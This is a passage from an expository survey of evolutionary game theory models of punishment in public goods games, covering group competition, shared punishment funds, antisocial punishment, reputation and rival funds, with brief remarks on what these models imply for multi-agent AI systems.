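Other parts of the model are more fragile. If punishers together lost the same total payoff however many of them took part, they would have to be much more common before selection favoured them. The gains also depend on punished agents contributing in later rounds, as in Krasnow and colleagues' argument for modest punishment. The model also gives defectors no way to strike back. The title of a 2014 book chapter sums up the objection to this assumption: *Coordinated Punishment Does Not Proliferate When Defectors Can Also Punish Cooperators*.

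### Competition between groups

Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis, Samuel Bowles and Peter Richerson proposed a different solution in *The Evolution of Altruistic Punishment* (2003). Their simulation has 128 groups, one starting with only punishers and the other 127 with only defectors. *Model 11*, a programming tutorial, rebuilds the simulation and runs it for 2,000 periods.

Every agent begins each period with a payoff of 1. Contributing lowers an agent's payoff by 0.2, and agents that try to contribute fail 2% of the time. In a group of n, each punisher loses 0.2/n for every defector and reduces that defector's payoff by 0.8/n. Each agent then compares payoffs with another agent, usually from its own group but 1% of the time from a different one. If its own payoff is W and the other agent's is V, it copies the other's strategy with probability V/(V + W). Mutation changes 1% of strategies at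 random.

Groups also compete directly. In each period a group has a 1.5% chance of entering a contest with another group, and the loser's members adopt the winner's mix of strategies. If d₁ and d₂ are the proportions of defectors in the two groups, the first wins with probability

1/2 + (d₂ − d₁)/2

A group with no defectors always beats a group made up entirely of defectors. If 20% of one group and 30% of the other defect, the first group wins 55% of the time.

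Competition between groups can support punishment more easily than it can support contributing alone. Without punishment, a contributor earns 0.2 less than a defector in the same group, however many others contribute. A punisher earns less than a contributor who doesn't punish, by 0.2 times the proportion of defectors. This difference is 0.1 if half the group defects, but only about 0.004 if the only defections are the 2% made by mistake.

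At that point, imitation within the group hardly favours contributors over punishers. A punisher that meets a contributor has a 50.1% chance of copying it, while a contributor that meets an unpunished defector has a 56% chance of copying the defector. Occasional contests between groups are enough to keep punishers common, because defectors can spread in groups that lose their punishers, and groups full of defectors lose contests.

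The tutorial reports the following cooperation levels (the share of agents that are contributors or punishers), averaged over the second half of each run.

| Group size | Change from the standard settings | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | None | 84% |
| 32 | None | 70% |
| 32 | Copying between groups raised from 1% to 5% | 42% |
| 32 | No contests between groups | 16% |
| 32 | No punishment | 10% |

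These are single runs, so small differences may be due to chance, but removing either punishment or contests clearly destroys most of the cooperation. Copying between groups also lowers cooperation because it makes groups more alike, and contests between similar groups are decided almost at random. Cooperation falls as groups get larger, but more frequent contests offset this. With a 3% chance of a contest per period, cooperation holds up even in the tutorial's largest groups, which have 64 members.

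The starting conditions weaken this answer to the problem of rarity. Punishers make up less than 1% of the initial population, but they are all in one group, where the only defections to punish are each other's mistakes. The simulation therefore shows how punishment can spread from group to group, but not how the first group of punishers forms. Chance could produce one quite easily if groups have four members, but much less easily if they have 32.

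Punishment can also spread and persist while lowering the agents' own payoffs, which fails the third test. In the tutorial's version, contributions help a group win contests but bring its members no other benefit. Each agent's payoff is 0.8 in a population of contributors and 1 in a population of defectors.

Lehmann, Rousset and colleagues (2007) raised a more basic problem in *Strong Reciprocity or Strong Ferocity?*. As Boyd, Gintis and Bowles summarize it, punishment can evolve only when it is linked to cooperation. The 2003 simulation has this link, since every punisher also contributes and an agent copies both habits or neither. Contests reward contributing, so punishing spreads with it. If agents could copy the two habits separately, punishing would have to spread by increasing other agents' contributions, which would also benefit non-punishers in the same group. Galan and Izquierdo's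 doubts about Axelrod's metanorms game concern a similar link, between punishing defectors and punishing those who fail to punish.

Boyd, Gintis and Bowles replied that their quorum model depends much less on such a link, because punishers and non-punishers contribute under exactly the same conditions after the first round. They reported that punishment can evolve even without the weak link that remains. The criticism therefore damages the 2003 simulation more than the quorum model.

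### Combining an exit with group competition

*Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection* (Shin, Vallury and colleagues, 2022) added loners to the 2003 simulation. It also gave contributions a direct benefit, so that each agent earns 1.3 if everyone in its group contributes and 1 if everyone defects. It varied the loner payoff from 0.8 to 1.3 and the group size from 20 to 120.

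In groups of 80 or more, the exit raised cooperation only when the loner payoff was between about 0.8 and 1, and it worked best at 0.95. At 1.05, cooperation fell well below its level without an exit. In groups of 20 to 60, the exit did not raise cooperation at any loner payoff.

This is almost the reverse of what Hauert and colleagues' condition would suggest. That condition requires the loner payoff to lie between the payoffs from universal defection and universal cooperation, here 1 and 1.3. The results differ because small numbers of contributors fare differently in the two games. In Shin and colleagues' game, the benefit depends on the proportion of the whole group, including loners, that contributes. Two contributors among 98 loners get almost nothing back and earn about 0.8 each, so nobody copies them. If the loner payoff is above 1, loners can displace defectors, but contributors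 cannot then displace loners. Mathew and Boyd identified this problem in projects that need many participants.

A loner payoff just below 1 also helps by leaving punishers with fewer defectors to punish. Defectors in a group with many punishers may earn less than loners and become loners themselves, though unpunished defectors have no reason to leave. However, some punishers also become loners, and in small groups this cancels or outweighs the benefit.

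### What each route needs from a population

The routes place different and partly conflicting demands on a population.

| Route | Needs | Breaks down when |
|---|---|---|
| Opting out | An exit that pays better than universal defection, and projects that a few agents can run profitably | Agents can't leave, free riders can do solitary work as well, or projects need many contributors |
| Waiting for a quorum | Costly signals, punishment that gets cheaper with numbers, repeated rounds and some assortment | Groups form at random, signals are cheap or defectors can retaliate |
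| Competition between groups | Groups that replace one another, little copying between them, and a first group of punishers | Copying makes groups alike or contests stop |

An exit requires agents to know the least, because they can leave a failing project without knowing who caused it to fail. *Optional participation only provides a narrow scope for sustaining cooperation* (2024) notes this advantage over approaches that require agents to identify free riders, but as its title says, the scope for sustaining cooperation this way is narrow. Punishers that become established because agents can exit must still identify free riders to fine them. A quorum requires each agent to know more, including how many others have signalled and whether the last defection was punished.

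The opting-out model works in a single well-mixed population, where any agent can copy any other, but copying this freely weakens competition between groups. For AI agents, the operator largely chooses between these conditions. Replacing a whole failing team with a copy of a successful one creates selection between groups, and placing several copies of one agent in the same team creates assortment. Copying the highest-earning individuals into every team makes the teams more alike, which erodes punishment in the simulations.

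## When does a shared punishment fund keep itself going?

A shared fund collects its fees in advance, so it reveals second-order free riders even when nobody defects, which peer punishment does not. Sigmund and colleagues built their model to see which system survives when agents copy higher earners.

### Five strategies

Groups of five, drawn at random from a population of 100, get the chance to play the Mutual Aid game, in which the other members share each contribution. A contribution is c = 1 and the multiplier is r = 3. Agents follow one of five strategies:

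- Contributors pay 1 into the public good and nothing else.
- Defectors join the game and pay nothing.
- Loners stay out and receive 1.
- Peer punishers contribute, then pay 0.7 for each defector in the group, who loses 0.7 to each of them.
- Fund supporters contribute and also pay a fee G = 0.7 into the fund beforehand. Each offender loses B = 0.7 for every fund supporter in its group.

Sigmund and colleagues compared two rules for the fund. The lenient rule fines only defectors. The strict rule adds second-order punishment by imposing the same fine on anyone who contributes to the public good but not to the fund. That includes peer punishers, who don't pay into the fund.

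The table gives the payoff of one agent that shares a group with four fund supporters.

| The fifth agent | Lenient rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fund supporter | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Contributor | 2 | −0.8 |
| Peer punisher | 2 | −0.8 |
| Defector | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Loner | 1 | 1 |

Under the lenient rule, a contributor that doesn't pay into the fund saves the fee and earns 0.7 more than an agent in a group of only fund supporters. This is worse than the drift that erodes peer punishment, because selection now favours agents that stop paying. Under the strict rule, the same contributor saves 0.7 but loses 2.8.

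The strict fund holds only if the total fine, B(N − 1), where N is the group size, exceeds what an offender saves. An offending contributor saves only G, and a defector saves c + G, which is 1.7 here. The fine is 2.8, which exceeds both.

The strict rule also avoids the regress of punishing those who fail to punish non-punishers. One payment finances every kind of fine, so an agent cannot pay to punish defectors without also paying to punish non-punishers. However, the model assumes this link by leaving out agents that pay the fee but support fines only for defectors. While everyone pays, such agents would presumably earn the same as the rest and could spread by drift.

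### Long-run frequencies

Sigmund and colleagues calculated how often each strategy prevails when mutation is very rare and agents always copy the higher earner. The last column of the table combines these frequencies for a population of 100 with the payoffs above.

| Punishment available | Contributors | Defectors | Loners | Fund supporters | Peer punishers | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
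| None | 25% | 25% | 50% | – | – | 1.00 |
| Lenient fund | 29% | 29% | 29% | 14% | – | 1.04 |
| Strict fund | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | – | 1.30 |
| Peer punishment | 2% | 2% | 2% | – | 94% | 1.94 |
| Peer punishment and lenient fund | 2% | 2% | 1% | 0.3% | 95% | 1.95 |
| Peer punishment and strict fund | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.30 |

With a lenient fund, the population cycles through four strategies. Contributors displace fund supporters, defectors displace contributors, and loners displace defectors. Contributors and fund supporters are then equally likely to displace loners. Each stage lasts equally long on average, but fund supporters take over in only half of the cycles, so they predominate one seventh of the time and the other three strategies two sevenths each.

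With a strict fund, the cycle stops the first time fund supporters take over, because no single mutant can then earn more than they do. The fund still needs loners to get started, because defectors take over if the game is compulsory.

The strict fund prevails over peer punishment because it lasts longer. A lone fund supporter among peer punishers pays the fee and earns less than they do, so it can't displace them. But peer punishers eventually drift into contributors who don't punish, after about 400 mutations on average in a population of 100. Defectors then take over, followed by loners, which gives fund supporters another chance to spread, and once they take over, they stay.

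The 100% figure applies to the limiting case of rare mutation and strict copying, but the fund also has an advantage outside that case. In simulations without second-order punishment, a mutation rate of about 1% was enough to destroy cooperation among peer punishers and leave mostly loners. The strict fund withstood much higher rates.

### The price of stability

When everyone cooperates, peer punishers have nobody to punish and earn (r − 1)c = 2. Fund supporters earn (r − 1)c − G = 1.3, because they pay the fee G whether or not anyone offends. Loners earn 1, so the fee uses up 70% of what agents gain by cooperating instead of staying out. With a fee above 1, agents would do better alone and the fund could not form.

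Sigmund and colleagues describe this as trading efficiency for stability. The strict fund passes the third test against a population with no punishment, which averages 1.0. It fails against peer punishment, which averages 1.94 even though it breaks down about 6% of the time. Selection still ends with the fund, because the long-run outcome depends on which arrangement other strategies can displace.

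### When agents can see the fund

Agents in this model decide whether to contribute without knowing whether their group has a fund. In *Sanctions as honest signals* (Schoenmakers, Hilbe and colleagues, 2014), agents learn this before they decide. The fund is set up if at least one agent pays the fee, and it then fines every defector. This later model also adds opportunists, which never pay the fee and contribute only if a fund exists.

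Opportunists act like defectors where there is no fund, so they can spread among defectors by drift. The first agent to pay the fee then makes all four opportunists in its group contribute. That agent earns 1.3, while opportunists in other groups earn 0. Paying the fee therefore spreads even when it starts out rare, including in a compulsory game.

It doesn't take over completely, because an opportunist in a group with a payer earns 2. The population settles where both strategies earn the same, at a share of opportunists x that satisfies

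xⁿ⁻¹ = G/((r − 1)c)

With groups of n = 5 and the same fee, the right-hand side is 0.35 and x is about 0.77. 23% of agents pay, 73% of groups have a fund, and the average payoff is 1.3. This matches the strict fund's payoff without fining non-payers. The result depends on fairly strong selection. At an imitation strength of 0.1 or less, the population cycles between strategies instead.

Whether fining non-payers raises agents' income depends on how the fund's costs grow with the number of payers. In both models above, each additional payer adds a full fee to the total cost. *Democratic decisions establish stable authorities that overcome the paradox of second-order punishment* (Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues, 2014) instead assumes that a fund has a large fixed cost, which its payers split. Without fines for non-payers, the theory predicts that each agent pays with a probability of 25.6% and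 earns 0.73 euros a round. With fines, it predicts that everyone pays, so each share is small and each agent earns 0.90 euros. Monitoring software probably also has mostly fixed costs. If so, a strict fund among AI agents may be less wasteful than the one in Sigmund and colleagues' model.

### Fixed neighbours and an abrupt threshold

*Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* (Perc, 2012) places agents on a square grid, where they play with and copy only their nearest neighbours. The model has no loners. Fund supporters pay a fee of 1, defectors pay a full fine, and contributors who don't support the fund pay a set fraction of that fine.

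Fund supporters differ from non-paying contributors only in paying the fee instead of the reduced fine. If the reduced fine is half the full one, the two strategies tie when the full fine is 2. The outcome of Perc's simulations switches abruptly at this point. With a fine of 1.99, the non-paying contributors eliminate the fund supporters and coexist with defectors. With a fine of 2.01, the fund supporters eliminate the non-paying contributors. The two runs look almost identical after each agent has had about 100 chances to copy a neighbour, and they reach their opposite outcomes by 10,000 chances. A short trial near such a threshold would be a poor test of whether a fund will last.

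Perc also checked whether the fund could pay for itself, charging it the full amount of every fine it imposes. It never balances while non-paying contributors survive, because they survive only where they have driven out the fund's supporters. Once they are gone, the fund balances if the share of defectors is at most

fee/(fee + fine)

This is half the population if the fine equals the fee, and a third if it is twice the fee. The fund can therefore keep going with many defectors, provided that everyone else pays.

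In Perc's simulations, the grid, rather than loners, protects cooperation. A third of the agents support the fund at the start, so the simulations do not test whether a fund can spread from only a few supporters. A fund with a negative balance also keeps fining as before. A fund that had to stop when its money ran out could collapse where Perc's survives.

### Starting a fund in a large population

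In a population of 100, a fund starts by luck, when a second supporter appears among the loners before the first disappears. *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods* (Sasaki, Uchida and Chen, 2015) shows that this does not happen in very large populations, where chance averages out. In those populations, contributors, defectors and loners follow one another in cycles, and contributors do no better than average over a full cycle. A rare fund supporter earns what a contributor earns minus the fee, so it dies out.

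One proposed solution is a second fund that pays rewards. Rewarders contribute to the public good and pay into the reward fund, and an outside source adds to their payments, as a matching donor does for a charity. Everyone who contributes to the public good shares the rewards, but supporters of the punishment fund receive a larger share.

Rewarders can spread when rare because part of the enlarged reward comes back to them. The extra share then lets supporters of the punishment fund spread. As they take over, the reward fund empties, and fines for non-payers keep the punishment fund in place. This works whether or not agents can opt out of the game. Without fines for non-payers, the punishment fund appears only from time to time as the population cycles.

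The fund needs outside money only at the start. An operator could imitate this by temporarily subsidizing agents that pay the fee, but the fund would have to be strict before the subsidy ended.

### Bribes and paid enforcers

*Corruption Drives the Emergence of Civil Society* (Abdallah, Sayed and colleagues, 2013) adds corruptors to Sigmund and colleagues' model. A corruptor contributes nothing and pays the authority a bribe of 0.35 to avoid the fine. In this version, all five members, including the giver, share each contribution. One corruptor among four fund supporters earns 2.05, while each supporter earns 0.7, so the strict fund no longer keeps other strategies out.

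Harsher fines make corruption worse. When the fund's fines are low, peer punishers make up about 93% of the population and keep corruptors rare. When the fines are high, the fund drives out peer punishers, the only agents who could punish corruptors. Fund supporters then make up 35% of the population, loners 20%, corruptors 19% and defectors 11%. The share of agents contributing to the public good falls from about 95% to 49%.

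Cooperation recovers if some agents pay the fee and also punish offenders themselves. These hybrid punishers escape the fund's fines and reach 96% of the population even when those fines are high. But the population can drift towards agents that only pay the fee, which lets corruptors back in. A population of hybrids also earns less, at 1.3 per agent compared with 2 for peer punishers under a weak fund.

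The authority in this model follows a fixed rule and has no payoff of its own. Wang, Song and colleagues, in *Emergence of Punishment in Social Dilemma with Environmental Feedback*, treat enforcers as a separate population that copies its own higher earners. Each enforcer oversees one player and commits in advance to punish defection or to ignore it. How enforcers are paid then decides the outcome:

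- If committing to punish pays better whether the player cooperates or defects, even after the cost of punishing, the system ends with full punishment and full cooperation from any mixed starting point.
- If it pays better only when the player defects, their equations produce cycles. Cooperation leaves enforcers with no reason to stay committed, and defectors return once enough of them give up.
- If it pays better only when the player cooperates, the outcome depends on the starting point, and enforcement cannot spread among defectors when it is rare.

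A standing wage for enforcers is therefore safer than a bounty for each offender. But the model doesn't include a source for the wage, so it doesn't show whether the players would fund it.

### Voting for a fund

Agents could also create a fund by collective decision. In *Punishment institutions selected and sustained through voting and learning*, Vasconcelos, Dannenberg and Levin (2022) model agents that choose an institution by group vote or by moving to a group that has one, and that learn from their own and others' experience. These populations can adopt costly punishment, but the institution is at risk if the group that decides on it is not the group that shares the public good.

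Suppose five agents vote to make each other contribute 1, and the game triples the contributions. If only those five share the result, each gains 2 before any deduction for enforcement. If twenty agents share it, each receives 0.75, so the five lose 0.25 each and the other fifteen gain 0.75 each without contributing. Every group of five would do better to vote no, even though all twenty agents would gain 2 each if all four groups voted yes. The same problem could arise among AI agents if each operator set rules only for its own agents while agents from many operators shared one resource.

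Agents must also decide how severe the fines should be. In *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions*, they do this in a political game before they play the public goods game. They choose fines high enough to reduce free riding but not so high that the burden of enforcement outweighs the benefit. The model doesn't address the second-order free-rider problem, though, because agents selected as punishers have to punish.

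### Cheaper enforcement

Several recent papers study ways to reduce the cost of enforcement. *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (2025) models an institution that can either reward every cooperator or punish every defector by the same amount θ. Under the imitation rule, both have the same effect on selection because each changes the payoff gap between cooperators and defectors by θ, so the institution can choose whichever is cheaper. If rewards and fines are equally efficient and 10 of 100 agents cooperate, rewarding those 10 is cheaper than punishing the other 90. Once 90 cooperate, punishing the remaining 10 is cheaper. The institution needs to know exactly how many agents cooperate, and the model assumes that it does.

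*Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games* (Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki, 2025) studies the timing of harsh fines by peer punishers on a grid. Some punishers double both the fine and their own cost when at least half the group cooperates. This eliminates defectors at a basic fine about 15% lower than if punishers escalate in groups where most agents defect. Harsh fines where defectors dominate use up the punishers' payoff to little effect, whereas fines at the edge of a cooperative cluster help it expand. The actual saving is smaller, because escalating punishers charge twice the basic fine.

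An institution can also support peer enforcement instead of replacing it. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) models agents that can give up some of their own payoff to punish defectors or reward others, alongside an outside institution that selection cannot remove. On a grid, subsidies for peer punishers raised cooperation, while subsidies for ordinary cooperators made almost no difference. Fining peer punishers nearly eliminated cooperation, which suggests that a strict fund could undermine cooperation if it treats peer punishers as offenders.

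The policies that produced the most cooperation did not produce the highest total payoff. Peer punishment reduces the payoffs of both the punisher and the target, whereas a reward can add more to one agent's payoff than it takes from another's. Rewarders therefore did more to raise the population's total payoff, although punishers were better at holding back defectors. Defectors still survived under every policy that Nguyen and colleagues tried on the grid, and they took over completely when peer incentives were weak.

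## What happens when agents can also punish cooperators?

In most models so far, only contributors can punish. This assumption favours cooperation before selection begins. Hauert and colleagues' opting-out model, for example, has four strategies, of which two contribute, one defects and one opts out. The only punisher is a contributor. In experiments by Herrmann and colleagues, however, some people punished contributors, which is known as antisocial punishment. An AI agent with a tool for fining others could also use it against anyone, including contributors.

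García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, argue that a model should include every strategy that is computationally equivalent to those it already contains. A rule to fine contributors is as simple as a rule to fine defectors, because both require an agent to observe only whether someone contributed. If a model omits the rule to fine contributors, prosocial punishment (punishing those who don't contribute) may succeed because of the modeller's choice of strategies. Even strategies that stay rare can change the outcome by helping other strategies invade.

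### Punishment as self-defense

In *The evolution of anti-social punishment in optional public goods games*, Rand and Nowak (2011) added the missing strategies to the opting-out model. Each agent contributes, defects or stays out, and decides separately for contributors, defectors and loners whether to punish them, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 strategies. Rand and Nowak calculated the long-run outcome under rare mutation for 100,000 random combinations of the multiplier, loner payoff, fee and fine.

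| Punishment available | Average level of cooperation |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| Contributors can punish defectors | 87% |
| Anyone can punish anyone | 34% |

With all 24 strategies, cooperation stayed below 50% in more than 98% of the combinations.

Without punishment, the population cycles from contributors to defectors to loners and back to contributors. Contributors that punish defectors stop the cycle at a point where everyone cooperates, but defectors and loners that punish can stop it just as easily. Suppose groups have five members, the loner payoff is 1, the punisher's fee is 0.3 and the target's fine is 1. A loner that appears among four defectors who punish loners receives 1 and loses 4 in fines, ending with −3. Each defector loses only 0.3, so loners can't spread.

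Loners can keep contributors out in the same way. Two contributors who meet in a group with three loners gain 2 each from the game. If the loners punish contributors, each contributor loses 3 and ends with −1, while each loner ends with 0.4. Rand and Nowak found that loners did most of the punishing of contributors in their model.

Selection favours punishing whichever strategy would otherwise take over. On average, 40% of agents had a strategy that punishes contributors, 41% one that punishes defectors and 37% one that punishes loners. Punishment persists, but it lowers the population's average payoff because it adds fees and fines without increasing cooperation. Rand and Nowak compare this to a tragedy of the commons. Every agent would be better off if none punished, but a strategy that punished potential invaders would take over a population without punishment.

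High cooperation required a large multiplier and very weak punishment. In the parameter combinations where cooperation exceeded 65%, the average fine was 0.11, compared with 7.45 overall. Strong fines help every strategy resist invasion, so they protect defectors and loners as well as contributors. In the compulsory game, selection never favoured cooperation, and defectors that punish contributors were always the most common type.

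### Do loners punish?

The result depends on what loners can do. *Leaving the Loners Alone* (García and Traulsen, 2012) assumes that loners can neither punish nor be punished, which leaves nine strategies: four kinds of contributor, four kinds of defector and one kind of loner. Defectors can still punish contributors, but when selection is strong, cooperation returns to the level of the original model.

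This is because the cycle can now stop only among contributors. Loners displace defectors because defectors can't fine them, and contributors displace loners for the same reason. Antisocial punishment also does little to help a rare defector. With the same numbers, a defector among four contributors earns 2.4 if it doesn't punish and 1.2 if it punishes all four. Contributors in other groups earn 2, so the defector has an advantage only if it doesn't punish.

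Which version is more realistic depends on the setting. García and Traulsen suggest that in a group hunt, those who stayed at home may not know who did their share, and so can't punish selectively. On a software platform, the operator could decide whether agents that opted out can see and fine those that took part.

Rand and Nowak looked for evidence of loners who punish in two online experiments with groups of four. Each player had 40 cents, the multiplier was 2, and opting out paid 50 cents. In the first experiment, 73 people played an optional game and then a compulsory one with new partners. Those who had opted out contributed significantly less in the compulsory game. In the second, 196 people played an optional game and then a compulsory one with punishment, and stated in advance how they would treat a partner at each level of contribution. Those who had opted out spent significantly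 more on punishing partners who contributed the maximum.

These results fit the model's prediction that loners punish contributors, but the people punished as participants in a compulsory game, not as outsiders. Pancotto, Righi and Takács (2023) found conflicting evidence in two experiments outside the laboratory, in which a diverse group of people played optional and compulsory games with and without punishment. Low contributors, not loners, did most of the antisocial punishment. If that holds generally, the nine-strategy model describes people better than the 24-strategy model.

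### Frequent mutation

The recovery of cooperation in *Leaving the Loners Alone* also depends on mutation being rare. *Exploration dynamics in evolutionary games* (Traulsen, Hauert and colleagues, 2009) found that frequent mutation can promote cooperation because it keeps supplying punishers, who put defectors at a disadvantage. *Punishment does not promote cooperation under exploration dynamics* (Hauser, Nowak and Rand, 2014) showed that this benefit disappears if mutation also supplies antisocial punishers.

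The calculation is simplest when mutation is so frequent that all strategies are equally common. In a compulsory game with groups of five and a multiplier of 3, a player who contributes 1 gets 0.6 of it back, a net loss of 0.4. If players can only defect, contribute, or contribute and punish defectors, a defector meets 4/3 punishers on average and loses 1.33 to fines of 1 each. Punishing a defector carries a fee of 0.3, so contributors of both kinds pay an average of 0.2 in fees. They therefore earn about 0.73 more than defectors.

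If contributors and defectors can each punish contributors, defectors, both or neither, there are eight possible strategies. When all eight are equally common, an agent can expect two of its four group-mates to punish it whether or not it contributes. Contributors and defectors therefore pay the same fines and fees on average, so contributors again earn 0.4 less than defectors, as they would without punishment.

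Simulations with 100 agents gave similar results across intermediate and high mutation rates, in both optional and compulsory games. If loners could neither punish nor be punished, punishment harmed cooperation when mutation was frequent. Contributors and defectors then lost payoff by punishing each other, while loners lost nothing.

The cancellation assumes that mutation produces antisocial punishers as often as prosocial ones. This may not hold for AI agents if a language model rewrites their prompts. If it rarely produced prompts that tell agents to fine contributors, the outcome would be closer to that of the older models.

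### Groups and neighbours

Powers, Taylor and Bryson (2012) found in *Punishment can promote defection in group-structured populations* that competition between groups, which can favour cooperation, does not reliably eliminate antisocial punishment. In their model, groups are drawn at random from a pool of 500 agents. Agents with higher payoffs leave more copies, so groups with more contributors grow larger. All agents then return to the pool, which shrinks back to 500 before new groups form.

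Each member gains 0.9 if everyone in the group contributes. Contributing lowers an agent's payoff by 0.1, but in a group of n the agent gets back 0.9/n from its own contribution. Without punishment, contributing therefore spreads in groups smaller than nine, where this share exceeds 0.1. The table shows how punishment changes this limit when groups last for one generation.

| Who can punish | Cooperation evolves in groups smaller than |
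|---|---|
| Nobody | 9 |
| Defectors can punish contributors | 7 |
| Contributors can punish defectors | 14 |
| Both | 9 |

If groups stay together for several generations before mixing, punishing defectors can sustain cooperation in larger groups, but here too the benefit is much smaller if agents can also punish cooperators.

Powers and colleagues' payoff formulas explain why. In a group of prosocial punishers and ordinary defectors, the punishers earn more than the defectors once they make up a third of the group. If the defectors also punish contributors, the threshold rises to 7/12 under the formulas, although the paper's text gives 5/12. Either way, fewer randomly formed groups start above the threshold. The simulations with both kinds of punishment began with equal numbers of all four types, so they do not test whether prosocial punishers can spread when they start out rare.

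Antisocial punishers have their own free riders, which are defectors that benefit when others drive out contributors but don't give up any payoff to punish them. Szolnoki and Perc (2017), in *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment*, found that this free-riding can preserve cooperation when agents play with and copy their nearest neighbours on a square grid.

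With a multiplier of 3 and only two types on the grid, defectors that punish contributors always eliminate contributors that punish defectors. Adding defectors that don't punish can reverse this result. Where the two kinds of defector meet near contributors, punishing lowers the payoff of the defectors that do it, so those that don't punish displace them. The contributors that punish defectors then displace the defectors that don't punish.

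A thin layer of these defectors can therefore form around a cluster of prosocial punishers and shield it from antisocial punishers. In one simulation, Szolnoki and Perc placed a small cluster with this layer and a large cluster without it on the same grid. The large cluster shrank, while the small one grew until prosocial punishers took over the whole population.

This works only if the fee for antisocial punishers to punish is high enough. With lower fees, the three types may coexist by displacing one another in cycles, or antisocial punishers may take over. If fees are too high relative to fines, both kinds of contributor die out. At a multiplier of 3.8, contributors can survive on the grid even without punishment, and antisocial punishers rarely become established.

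The rescue also requires a very large population. On a grid of 640,000 agents that started with a random mixture, prosocial punishers nearly died out before a surviving cluster began to grow. In a much smaller population, they could easily disappear by chance. The rescue does not occur in well-mixed populations because no protective layer can form there.

### Reputation

If agents can learn how others punish, punishing defectors can lead others to treat the punisher better. Hilbe and Traulsen (2012), in *Emergence of responsible sanctions without second order free riders*, modelled this in a two-player game. A donor can give up 1 so that a recipient gains b. The recipient can then give up γ to fine the donor. With probability λ, the donor knows in advance whom the recipient punishes.

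Some donors are opportunists, which help when they know that the recipient punishes only those who refuse. Suppose that when these opportunists know nothing about the recipient, they refuse to help. A recipient that punishes refusals then gains b with probability λ and pays γ the rest of the time. Its expected payoff is

λb − (1 − λ)γ

A recipient that never punishes gets 0 from the same donors, so punishing refusals pays when

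λ > γ/(γ + b)

With a benefit of 4 and a fee of 1, the threshold is 20%. Antisocial punishment targets agents that help, so it gives opportunists no reason to help the punisher.

When donors never knew the recipient's reputation, Hilbe and Traulsen's simulated populations ended up with almost no cooperation. Antisocial punishment then became common by drift, because with almost no helpers to punish, it had little effect on payoffs. When donors had a 30% chance of knowing the recipient's reputation (λ = 0.3), recipients soon switched to punishing refusals and donors to helping. This could happen even if the population began with only defectors that punish helpers. Drift first produced opportunists that didn't punish, and their presence made punishing refusals advantageous.

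The result held despite errors in perceiving reputations, and also when punished donors always retaliated, so that punishers lost as much as their targets. In public goods games, however, larger groups need a higher probability that players know one another's types for the result to hold. Agents in a large group would need accurate records of one another, and those records would have to follow an agent even when its operator copied or replaced it.

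Reputation can also help when agents can opt out. *Reputation and Punishment sustain cooperation in the Optional Public Goods Game* (2021) finds that reputation and punishment reinforce each other unless the social norm gives agents who opt out a worse reputation than defectors. When agents base their behavior on reputation, prosocial punishment falls greatly and antisocial punishment almost disappears.

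A more recent paper, *Probabilistic punishment proportional to the payoff difference* (Ohdaira, 2026), models a population in which contributors, defectors and loners can all punish. The probability that one agent punishes another is proportional to the difference between its own payoff and the other agent's average payoff. Ohdaira reports that this rule solves the problem of antisocial punishment. The rule is less useful if agents can't see what others earn, or can misreport it.

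### Rival funds

Defectors could also set up a fund to fine contributors. *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space* (García and Traulsen, 2019) includes this option in a version of Sigmund and colleagues' fund model. An agent can support a fund that fines defectors, a fund that fines contributors, both or neither. Supporting a fund reduces an agent's payoff by g = 0.7, and each agent the fund fines loses 1.5 for every supporter in its group. As before, groups have five members, and each contribution of 1 is multiplied by 3 and shared among the other four.

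In the simplest version, agents don't know which funds exist when they decide whether to contribute. Each agent either stays out or combines one of two actions in the game with one of four ways of supporting funds, which makes nine strategies. Adding the antisocial fund reduced cooperation by about 6 percentage points compared with a version that had only the fund against defectors.

The fund against contributors rarely lasted, but it helped defectors invade. A lone defector in a group with four contributors earns 3 − 0.7 = 2.3 if it supports the fund, while the four contributors get −0.25 each and contributors in other groups earn 2. The defector has this advantage because, unlike a peer punisher, it pays one fee however many contributors it fines.

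*The evolution of punishing institutions* (Salahshour, 2020) studies rival funds that, unlike the funds above, also fine agents for failing to support them. Contributors can pay into a fund that fines defectors, as well as contributors who don't support it. Defectors can pay into a fund that fines contributors, as well as defectors who don't support it. Groups have nine members, and agents can't opt out.

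If funds turn payments into fines efficiently, contributors that support their fund take over when the public good's multiplier is high, and defectors that support theirs take over when it is low. Neither kind of fund evolves if it spends too little on fining non-payers, or almost nothing on fining its main targets. Fines for non-payers, which stabilised the strict fund in the previous section, can therefore also stabilise a fund that suppresses cooperation.

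Salahshour started populations with a random mixture of strategies. When the multiplier is below the group size, a population made up of either fund's supporters is stable once established, as is a population of defectors with no fund. The simulations therefore show which institution wins when all strategies are common, but not that either can spread when its supporters are rare.

### When agents can see the funds

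García and Traulsen's 2019 model gives a much better result when agents learn which funds exist before they decide whether to contribute. An agent can face four situations: no fund, only the fund against defectors, only the fund against contributors, or both. It can contribute or defect in each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible plans. Combining these with the four ways of supporting funds gives 64 strategies, and the loner strategy brings the total to 65.

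With this full set of strategies, simulated populations of 50 agents spent most of their time in one kind of mixture. A minority paid into the fund for punishing defectors, and the rest were opportunists that paid into no fund and contributed to the public good only where that fund existed. Schoenmakers and colleagues had found the same mixture with fewer strategies, and the larger model shows that it also survives when agents can fund antisocial punishment.

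The payoffs explain the size of the minority. Let x be the share of opportunists and n the group size, and suppose that one supporter is enough to create a fund. A supporter always has a fund in its group, so everyone there contributes and it earns

rc − c − g

An opportunist earns rc − c if at least one of its n − 1 group-mates is a supporter. The probability that none of them is a supporter is xⁿ⁻¹, and in that case nobody contributes and the opportunist earns 0. Its average payoff is therefore

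(rc − c)(1 − xⁿ⁻¹)

The two strategies earn the same when (rc − c)xⁿ⁻¹ = g. Solving for x gives the equilibrium share of opportunists:

x* = (g/(rc − c))^(1/(n−1))

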